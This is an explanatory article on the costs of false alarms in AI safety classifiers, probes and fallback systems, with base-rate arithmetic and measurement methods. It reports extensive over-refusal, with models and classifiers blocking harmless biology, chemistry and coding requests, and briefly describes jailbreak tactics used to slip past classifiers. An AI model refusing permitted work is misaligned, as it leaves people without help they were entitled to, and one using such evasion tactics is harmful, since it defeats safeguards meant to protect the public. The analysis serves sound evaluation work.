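# The collateral damage of AI safety interventions triggered by false alarms

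## False alarms in AI safety systems and what they cost

Many companies that offer AI models to the public use an automatic safety check to look for requests that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The system behaves differently only when the check flags a request. Sometimes it flags a harmless one, and the person who asked gets no answer, or a worse one than the model would otherwise have given.

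In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safety system that blocked some harmless biology questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an anonymous tester's results from giving the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The safety system blocked all 15 high-school biology questions in the set, including one about natural selection in a population of giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, answered all 120. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a pupil who asked the giraffe question in the company's chat app would probably have got an answer from that model. The tester was using a command-line programming tool and got an error message instead.

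### The detector and the action

A gated intervention is a safety measure that a system applies only when a detector flags a request or an answer. The detector may be a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. It may also be a probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text), or the main model's own judgement, learned in training. The action is what the system does after the detector flags something.

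The simplest intervention is refusal, in which the model declines some or all of a request. Researchers call this over-refusal when the request was benign, meaning a full answer would have done no harm. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) treats over-refusal as a side effect of safety training and provides 80,000 generated prompts to measure it.

Steering changes a model's activations while the model runs. *GAPS* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an engineer records the model's activations on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, takes the average difference between the two, and adds that difference to the activations as the model writes. Adding it can make the text less fluent and less accurate, and the usual method adds it at every step, whether or not the context requires it.

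Fallback sends the flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one. The giraffe question would have triggered fallback in the chat app. Anthropic also uses fallback on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 for a narrower set of requests.

These measures are gated, meaning that an unflagged request goes to the ordinary model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When the first Fable came out, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Any harm fallback did to harmless work was therefore limited to the remaining sessions.

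### Counting the outcomes

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Detector fires | Detector does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Benign request** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that the detector flags, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. The two have different denominators, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble.

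Strictly, a true negative is a benign request that the detector passed, so a gated intervention, which acts only on flagged requests, never affects it. When people discuss the harm that safety measures do to benign requests, they sometimes use "true negatives" to mean all such requests, including those the detector wrongly flagged.

A false-alarm rate depends on the mix of benign requests used to measure it. In the anonymous test, the system blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall rate of 36% (43 of 120) therefore reflects the tester's choice of subjects as much as the detector. The same system would block a far smaller share of benign requests from users who mostly ask about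 spreadsheets, and a far larger share from a biology teacher.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector flags 99% of the dangerous requests and only 0.5% of the benign ones. That amounts to 99 correct flags and about 5,000 false alarms. Despite the detector's low error rates, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 2%.

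*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula under the heading of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging an alarm without asking how rare the danger is. Write p for the share of requests that are dangerous, s for the share of dangerous requests that the detector catches, and r for the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × r)

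When p is 0.0001, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every dangerous request instead of 99% of them would add only one correct flag and leave precision at about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would leave 500 false alarms and raise precision to about 17%, so most flags would still be wrong.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate and detect no rare events at all. In the example, a detector that never fired would be right about 99.99% of requests. Test sets can hide the problem too, since the example's actual detector would show a precision of 99.5% if half the requests in a test were dangerous. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives little weight to F1, a common score that combines precision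 with the share of dangerous cases caught, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. It instead caps the share of benign traffic that a monitor may flag. A developer can set this limit using benign traffic alone, however common misuse turns out to be.

The false-alarm rate is also a better measure of harm to ordinary users than precision, because it is the chance that a harmless request will be flagged. Precision is more useful to human reviewers, who can use it to estimate how much of their queue is wasted effort. In the example, 98% of flags are wrong, but only one in 200 benign requests is flagged.

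Real systems can have false alarm rates below 0.5%. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and that its successor refuses 0.05% of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained the 0.05% figure from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the share of all queries flagged, not the share of harmless ones, but the two are nearly equal when misuse is rare (0.51% and 0.50% in the worked example). At 0.05%, a million requests still lead to about 500 refusals.

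### From the number of false alarms to the harm

Counting false alarms does not measure what they cost. For that, one needs the loss per false alarm: how much worse the user's outcome is when the intervention fires on a benign request than it would have been without it. The total harm is then a product of three numbers:

total harm = number of benign requests × false-alarm rate × average loss per false alarm

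The total loss from false alarms is, by definition, the number of benign requests flagged times their average loss, because benign requests that the detector passes contribute nothing. This total leaves out costs that apply to every request, flagged or not, such as the computing power to run the detector. Anthropic reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and that the new system adds about 1%.

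If the false-alarm rate is zero, the product is zero, however crude the action. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test of a gated intervention on RWKV-6, a language model, using 100 benign prompts with alarming wording. The detector fired on none of them, and the model refused 32% of the prompts with or without the gate. Those refusals are real losses, but the gate did not cause them, which is why the definition of loss compares the outcome with what would have happened without the intervention. But 100 prompts is a small sample. The detector in the worked example, which raises 5,000 false alarms per million requests, would flag none of 100 benign prompts about 60% of the time.

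In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered a speech model that listens while it talks, so that it would respond better to interruptions. They then triggered the steering at random moments when nobody had interrupted. The quality of the model's answers fell gradually as these false triggers became more frequent.

The third term is the one published figures most often omit, and it can separate two systems that otherwise look identical. Imagine two services that each raise 5,000 false alarms. One refuses outright and loses a whole answer each time, while the other falls back to a model whose answers are, hypothetically, a tenth less useful. The first service loses the equivalent of 5,000 answers and the second loses 500. Real systems also differ in how they respond to a flag, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models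 in your conversation with Fable 5* describes several outcomes of the same flag. In the company's apps, the system by default reruns the request on an Opus model, and the conversation stays there until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses. Developers using the programming interface get a substitute answer only if they configured one in advance. Where one program coordinates several AI agents, as the anonymous tester noted, a single blocked request can halt the whole job, so one false alarm can lose much more than one answer.

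At the other extreme, a false alarm may barely affect the user. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a low-compute probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the share that the system finally refused. Nearly all of those flags led only to a second check, so the probe's flag rate alone would make the system seem far more disruptive than it was.

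*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and found the same gap between flags and consequences. A single run of the system had a false-positive rate of either 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on which of its decisions the analyst counted as a detection. The system also referred 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, a burden missing from the usual table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

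How much a user loses by fallback also varies from one request to the next, because it depends on how far apart the two models are in ability on that task. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data, and wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the long and detailed plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. But Patro had already moved several other programs between languages, mostly with Opus models, and found that the work went fairly smoothly.

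### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

A detector can fire on a benign request because it has misclassified it or because its developer deliberately set it to. Some dangerous requests look almost exactly like harmless ones, and a developer who fears the dangerous ones enough will block both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company's classifiers "can make mistakes" and says that the company therefore deliberately sets them to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin. Mistaken and deliberate blocks of benign requests are both false alarms, and the user loses the answer in either case.

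The giraffe question shows how hard it can be to tell a misfire from a deliberate policy from outside. The tester called the pattern a "mis-fire", but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. On that account the block was policy, but policy does not explain why four virology questions got through while every school question failed, which is the reverse of what anyone worried about dangerous viruses would choose.

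Mistaken blocks and deliberate ones need different remedies. Better training examples and clearer rules can correct a mistake without letting through additional dangerous requests. A developer can lift a deliberate block only by accepting more risk or controlling it another way, such as checking who is asking. A more accurate detector also helps, but only by easing the tradeoff between blocking harmless requests and accepting risk. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. That drop reflects both corrected mistakes and relaxed policy, and Anthropic did not say how much each contributed. It chose to keep blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design.

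In cybersecurity, even Anthropic's own account blurs the line between mistaken and intended blocks. Anthropic lists debugging and translating code into more secure languages among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block, but it attributes any such blocks to a deliberate safety margin. Patro's request to rewrite a C++ program in Rust fell under two such policies. Rust is designed to prevent memory errors, so the request fits the list of benign uses, and a flag from the cybersecurity classifier would look like a mistake. But the program analyses genetic data, and a flag from the biology classifier of June 2026 would have been what Anthropic intended.

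## How safety detectors decide, and why they flag harmless requests

Every detector scores an input, which may be the words of a request, the whole conversation or the model's activations. The intervention fires when the score passes a threshold. The kind of input and the detector's training examples largely determine which harmless requests it flags.

### Keyword filters

A keyword filter compares the text of a request with a list of words and phrases. The score is the number of matches, weighted if some words count for more, and a single match may be enough to flag the request. The filter doesn't consider what the words mean together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer might type to stop a running program. A filter with "kill" on its list would flag that question but let through a murder plot that didn't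 use the word.

### Probes

A probe takes activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds very little work. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

logit = w · h + b

Here h stands for the activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), w for the weights and b for a constant. A standard function then converts the logit, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1.

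The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, also carries information from token to token, so each score reflects the earlier conversation. It flags a conversation as soon as a token's score passes a threshold. The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which a model used software tools. They then set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations.

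A brief spike in a detector's score can flag a long, harmless conversation, because one high score is enough. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the logits of neighbouring tokens. Probes also make mistakes on material unlike their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's misuse detectors, identifies the shift from short to long inputs as a particular difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science requests than their separate classifiers did.

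### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in January 2025, were two language models trained to recognise dangerous text. Training began with a constitution, a written list of forbidden content (such as how to acquire restricted chemicals) and allowed content (such as explanations of high-school chemistry). A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then added translations, paraphrases and versions containing known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past safeguards.

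One classifier estimated the probability that the user's prompt was harmful. The other scored the model's answer after every token and cut it off if a score passed a threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on several sets of harmless requests below fixed limits.

A classifier of this kind reproduces any errors or overly broad categories in its rules. The prompt classifier's instructions required it to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, whatever the message said, so a request that taught the model a cipher for a children's treasure hunt would be flagged. The classifiers also flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so the researchers attributed them more to limited understanding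 of chemistry than to the method itself.

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then improved the method, partly by expanding the list of allowed content, and refusals under a similar set of rules fell to about 1.74%. The increases mentioned earlier, 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation, are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

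### Two-stage detection

Attackers found ways around the separate classifiers. Some scattered a dangerous question through computer code, and others told the model to use harmless names for chemicals in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

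Their final design, published in January 2026, is the one described earlier, in which a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a costlier classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −4, or about 2%. The final logit is −0.7, or 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the exchange would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

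The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power required to run the new classifier on everything, and 3.5% of what the previous generation needed. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system on live traffic. Comparing 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38% would suggest a nearly eightfold improvement, but those two figures come from systems with different rules and from different samples of traffic. An intermediate design with two language-model classifiers refused even less, 0.036%.

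The reduction did not come from weaker protection. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to attack each system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one.

In a simpler arrangement, a system blocks a request only when both of its detectors flag it. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, explains that if the detectors make their mistakes independently, their false-alarm rates multiply, and so do the shares of dangerous requests they catch. For example, a classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests and flags 1% of benign ones could be placed behind a check that uses little compute, catches 99.9% and flags 10%. Together they would catch 98.9% and flag 0.1%, so false alarms would fall tenfold while the system missed one more dangerous request in a thousand.

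The developer can let the lightweight check flag 10% of benign requests because a flag leads only to a closer look. The check's threshold must be low because any dangerous request it passes never reaches the classifier. To make up for those misses, the developer can also lower the classifier's threshold, which uses up some of the tenfold saving.

All of this depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If the classifier also flags every benign request that the first check flags, it removes no false alarms. *Agentic Security* describes two differently worded prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did, which is encouraging. But they measured agreement on attempted attacks, and detectors that disagree about attacks might still flag the same harmless chemistry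 requests.

### The model's own refusals

A model can also learn to refuse without a separate detector. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the conversation, and it refuses when it generates the opening words of a refusal. The total probability of refusing, which Lu and colleagues tracked during training, is the closest equivalent to a detector's score. If the model refuses too often, developers have no separate threshold to adjust.

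Lu and colleagues trained three fairly small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of the models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusal rates for harmless requests with alarming wording passed 20%. Both kinds of refusal rose together during training. The researchers' explanation is that training on one request changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. By their measure, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes were similar from the start of training to the end.

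Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful requests. For example, if the training data pair "How do I kill my neighbour?" with a refusal, the model may link refusal to the phrase "how do I kill" as well as to the intent to kill a person, because nothing in the example shows which part matters. It may then refuse "How to kill a python process", which has similar wording but no such intent. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers, and they can be as ordinary as "Can you help me".

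To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 71.4% after training that gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and answers to benign requests a weight of 0.8.

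The researchers then had GPT-4o rephrase the rewritten requests to be progressively less like the originals. Refusals fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. Refusals by Llama 2, which was trained by a different method, also fell, from 66.9% to 31.7%. When the researchers trained the Llama 3 model on refusals alone, it refused every rewritten request and 96.4% of the most distant rephrasings. That result is less informative because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

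Xue and colleagues also compared activations and found that everyday requests Llama 2 refused were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered. This is only a correlation, but a training experiment supports the link. Training on 248 rewritten requests paired with helpful answers reduced refusals on one set of everyday requests to 21.1%, compared with 57.2% after training on about 22,000 general instructions, but it also allowed more attacks to succeed.

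The account is persuasive on the whole, but the rephrasing test changed more than a request's distance from the training data. The most distant versions also left out details such as the filing cabinet, and a request about obtaining documents may seem safer because it is vague. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which could miss partial refusals.

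### Topics that harmless and harmful requests share

A detector can handle alarming words well and still fail on sensitive subjects. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Each probe measured how far a request's activations lay along the line from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

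The probes flagged at most 1.2% of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a standard test of questions like the one about the Python process. Schwarz then tried 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, one asking for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. The probes flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs, including 69 of 70 for one model.

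The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. But harmless requests on sensitive topics often scored higher than harmful requests on other topics, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. Other types of probe that Schwarz trained on the same examples had lower false alarm rates, from 0% to 21%, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

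Detectors based on word and letter patterns, the closest thing in the study to a keyword filter, flagged 66% and 80% of the harmless requests and 73% and 79% of their harmful counterparts. They barely distinguished between the two.

The training examples seem largely responsible. If nearly every harmful example concerns weapons or hacking and the harmless ones concern everyday matters, a detector can score well by recognising the topic. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs from three of the models, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate fell to between 4% and 11%. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original training had not picked it out. A language model wrote the pairs to be difficult, so the 69% to 99% range does not show how detectors perform on ordinary traffic.

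Better examples cannot help a detector when the text of a request doesn't show whether it is harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle categories, high-risk dual use, includes breaking into systems, which criminals do but which companies also hire people to do as a test. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A hired tester and a criminal could send the same request, and a detector given only that request must treat them alike, so Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both.

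Legitimate biology research can also look dangerous. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Information from outside the conversation can help reduce false alarms. Anthropic runs programmes that verify security professionals and life scientists and apply fewer restrictions to them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is also factoring in signals about how far it can trust an account.

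### Text the user never typed

A detector may read much more than the user's message. Anthropic warns users of Fable 5 that its checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. The same applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If someone asks for a summary of server logs that record an attempted break-in, the detector will read about the break-in even if the request doesn't mention security.

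This may explain some of the complaints that followed Fable 5's release. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who wrote that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". If the post was about hacking, its text could have triggered the block. But Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a block, and the user had typed those words.

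Reading more text also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it has a 0.05% chance of flagging any one harmless document, and these chances are independent, a job that requires a model to read 100 such documents has almost a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by whole conversations for the related reason that one false flag can interrupt an entire session.

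A flagged request can also trigger the detector again, because it stays in the conversation history after the switch from Fable 5 to an Opus model. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the detector may flag the conversation again because of that request, even if the new question is harmless. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message to avoid this.

### Users who work near a guarded topic

A low false-alarm rate on all traffic can conceal a high one near weapons, pathogens or hacking. If q is the share of benign requests that concern a guarded topic:

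overall rate = q × (rate near the topic) + (1 − q) × (rate elsewhere)

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of all benign requests, and 1% of benign requests concern guarded topics. If it flagged no other benign requests, it could flag as many as 5% of the ones on guarded topics. If those made up only 0.1% of benign requests, the figure could be as high as 50%.

Measured rates do rise sharply near guarded topics:

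| Detector | Broad or everyday material | Harmless material near a guarded topic |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical-weapons version (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38% more refusals in Claude.ai conversations | 3.4% more in chemistry conversations |
| Iris Cyber Probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 0.56% of coding sessions | 5.73% of security requests |
| Kimi K3, a general language model used as a detector (Alfano and colleagues) | 0.03% of coding sessions | 2.93% of security requests |

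The two columns are not perfectly comparable. The coding figures count whole sessions and the security figures count single requests, which should make the gap look smaller than it is, since a long session offers more opportunities for a false alarm. But the security requests come from a test designed to provoke needless refusals, which makes the gap look larger. Even so, the false-alarm rate was about nine or ten times as high on security requests as on ordinary coding for the two specialised detectors, and nearly a hundred times as high for Kimi K3. A security engineer choosing between the detectors would learn very little from their results on ordinary coding.

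Raising the threshold helps these users, but less than the overall rate suggests. At a higher threshold, the Iris probe's false alarm rate fell by 84% on coding sessions, to 0.09%, but by only 65% on security requests, to 2.00%. The probe also caught fewer of the harmful requests in the same security test, 67.6% instead of 78.7%.

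## How to measure the harm done to harmless requests

The false-alarm rates given so far measure how often detectors fire on harmless requests, but not how much worse the answers became. To measure that, a tester has to know how the model would have answered the same request without the intervention.

### Three runs of the same request

A developer who controls the whole system can put each benign request through it three times. In the first run the intervention is off. In the second the system works as deployed, so the intervention applies only if the detector fires. In the third the developer forces the intervention on, whatever the detector decides. Graders then score the answers on one scale, say from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as it could be). For request number i, the loss is the paired difference:

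dᵢ = sᵢ(off) − sᵢ(forced on)

Here is an invented example with five requests:

| Benign request | Score, off | Score, forced on | Loss | Does the detector fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a recipe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| Draft a letter to a landlord | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | No |
| Explain how a vaccine works | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Debug a network script | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |

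The detector fires on two of the five benign requests, so the false-alarm rate is 40%. The loss per false alarm is the average loss on those two requests, 0.5. Multiplying the rate by the loss per false alarm gives an average harm of 0.2 per benign request, which matches the drop in the average score from 0.86 with the intervention off to 0.66 as deployed.

Averaging the loss over all five requests would give 0.24, less than half the true loss per false alarm, because in this example the forced intervention harms the flagged requests most. This could easily happen in practice, since requests near a guarded topic are often technical ones that a weaker model handles badly.

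The first two runs would be enough if false alarms were common, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a developer would need about 200,000 benign requests to collect 100 false alarms. The developer can get an estimate much sooner by forcing the intervention on a few hundred benign requests, provided they closely resemble the flagged ones.

Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% rate by shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic but does not act on it. Every user gets the ordinary answer, so the developer already has the answer without the intervention for each flagged request. The developer could then generate the answer with the intervention and compare the two, to measure how much worse the intervention makes the answer as well as how often it would be triggered.

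### Separating the harm from noise

Using the same requests in every run removes much of the random variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average paired difference over n requests:

standard error = √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) = Var(off) + Var(forced) − 2 × Cov(off, forced)

The covariance is high when requests that score well in one run also score well in the other. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, just as doubling the number of requests would.

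*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used pairing to compare two versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, with five attempts at each. In 703 matched attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 112 times when Opus 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. Counting prompts is safer than counting attempts, because repeated attempts at the same prompt are not independent. By majority vote, 23 prompts changed to a refusal and none changed the other way, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

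Treating related requests as independent makes results look too certain. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for many questions sharing a passage. Requests from one conversation, or paraphrases of one question, also need to be grouped in the calculation.

Models also vary from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. A simple safeguard is to compare two samples from the same unchanged model, as the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If two runs with the intervention off differ from each other as much as they differ from the deployed run, the tester has not detected any harm.

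Repeating each request also makes the estimate more precise, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are scored right or wrong, taking two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and taking four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in that example, so any further reduction requires more questions.

### What outsiders can do instead

Outside testers usually cannot switch off a company's detector. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would have been a good stand-in for Fable 5 with the detector off, but Anthropic had not released it publicly. Testers have had three other substitutes, each with its own bias.

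Comparing the guarded model with a different model mixes the effect of the detector with the difference in ability between the two models. If the comparison model is weaker, the measured loss is too small, because the guarded model would have given the user a better answer without the detector. The error is greatest when the comparison model is also the fallback for flagged requests, as Opus 4.8 was for Fable 5 in June. Flagged requests then get the same model in both arms of the comparison, so the measured loss is about zero however much better Fable 5 would have been.

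Another method is to compare a model's results before and after an update. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release and brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a set of software-engineering tasks fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model solved 243 of 480 professional-services tasks, compared with 246 before.

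This pattern fits a cybersecurity detector that fires on debugging, and Mercor blames the classifier. But a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave the original model's average as 22.6 steps per professional-services task, while the later report gives 14.3 for the same model. Mercor had evidently changed how it ran the tasks or counted steps. The number of solved tasks is the same in both reports, so the scores may be unaffected. The before-and-after comparison also leaves out any harm from the detectors that Fable 5 already had in June.

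The last substitute is to compare flagged tasks with unflagged ones. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The 5.2-point difference may overstate or understate the loss, because the flagged tasks could have been harder or easier to begin with.

There is some evidence that the diverted tasks were easier. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when it took the test alone, less than the pass rate on the diverted tasks. If the diverted tasks were easier, Fable 5 would have passed more than 22.8% of them, and the true loss was more than 5.2 points. But the switch happened partway through tasks, so Fable 5's earlier work may have raised the pass rate. A tester could correct for difficulty by running Opus 4.8 alone on the diverted and undiverted tasks and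 subtracting the difference between its two pass rates.

### What the rate is a share of

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, recorded fallback in about 8% of its test tasks, and in 9% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted whole sessions by ordinary users, while Artificial Analysis counted tasks from a set with many science questions, which produced most of the fallbacks.

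Neither figure is a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's figure includes sessions where the detector correctly caught something dangerous. The test tasks were presumably almost all benign, but they included a higher proportion of advanced science questions than most users ask.

A company could truthfully publish very different false-alarm rates for the same system, depending on whether it counts requests, sessions or users. Suppose that 5% of sessions contain exactly one false alarm and the rest contain none, and that every session has 20 requests, all benign. The false-alarm rate per request is then 0.25%. If each user has 20 sessions a month, and the sessions are independent, about 64% of users will get at least one false alarm in a month.

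A drop in interventions per session does not necessarily mean that fewer sessions are interrupted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If each interrupted session went from five interventions to two, the number of interventions would fall by 60%, but the share of sessions interrupted would stay the same.

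The measured refusal rate also depends on the test prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts from OR-Bench, 4.22% from XSTest and 2.80% from BOLD, a set of prompts taken from Wikipedia.

Analysts can also distort a rate by leaving out awkward cases. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. One way of scoring the test leaves out refusals, which excludes more than a third of the benign cases even though the user got no answer in them.

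### How small chances add up over many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish one job, and a detector may check each of them, so the risk adds up as it does when a model reads many documents. If the chance of a false alarm is r at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 0.5% and 100 steps, the chance is about 39%. Mercor's June figures provide examples of realistic lengths. Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps on the professional-services tasks, which would make the chance about 11% at the same r. A Gemini model averaged 59.4 steps on the same tasks, which would make it about 26%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 steps, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01% per step.

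Steps in one job are rarely independent, since they usually concern the same subject. Suppose that nine jobs in ten never trigger the detector, while the tenth has a 5% chance of triggering it at each step. The average rate per step is still 0.5%. Over 100 steps, however, only about 10% of all jobs will meet a false alarm, and these include almost every vulnerable job. In this case, the formula that assumes independence overstates the number of interrupted jobs and doesn't show that nearly all the interruptions affect the same people.

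The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it occurs. In the protein-design work that Weidener and colleagues describe, each step requires the result of the previous one, so a refusal at step 90 wastes far more work than one at step 2.

### The test of Fable 5 on 120 questions

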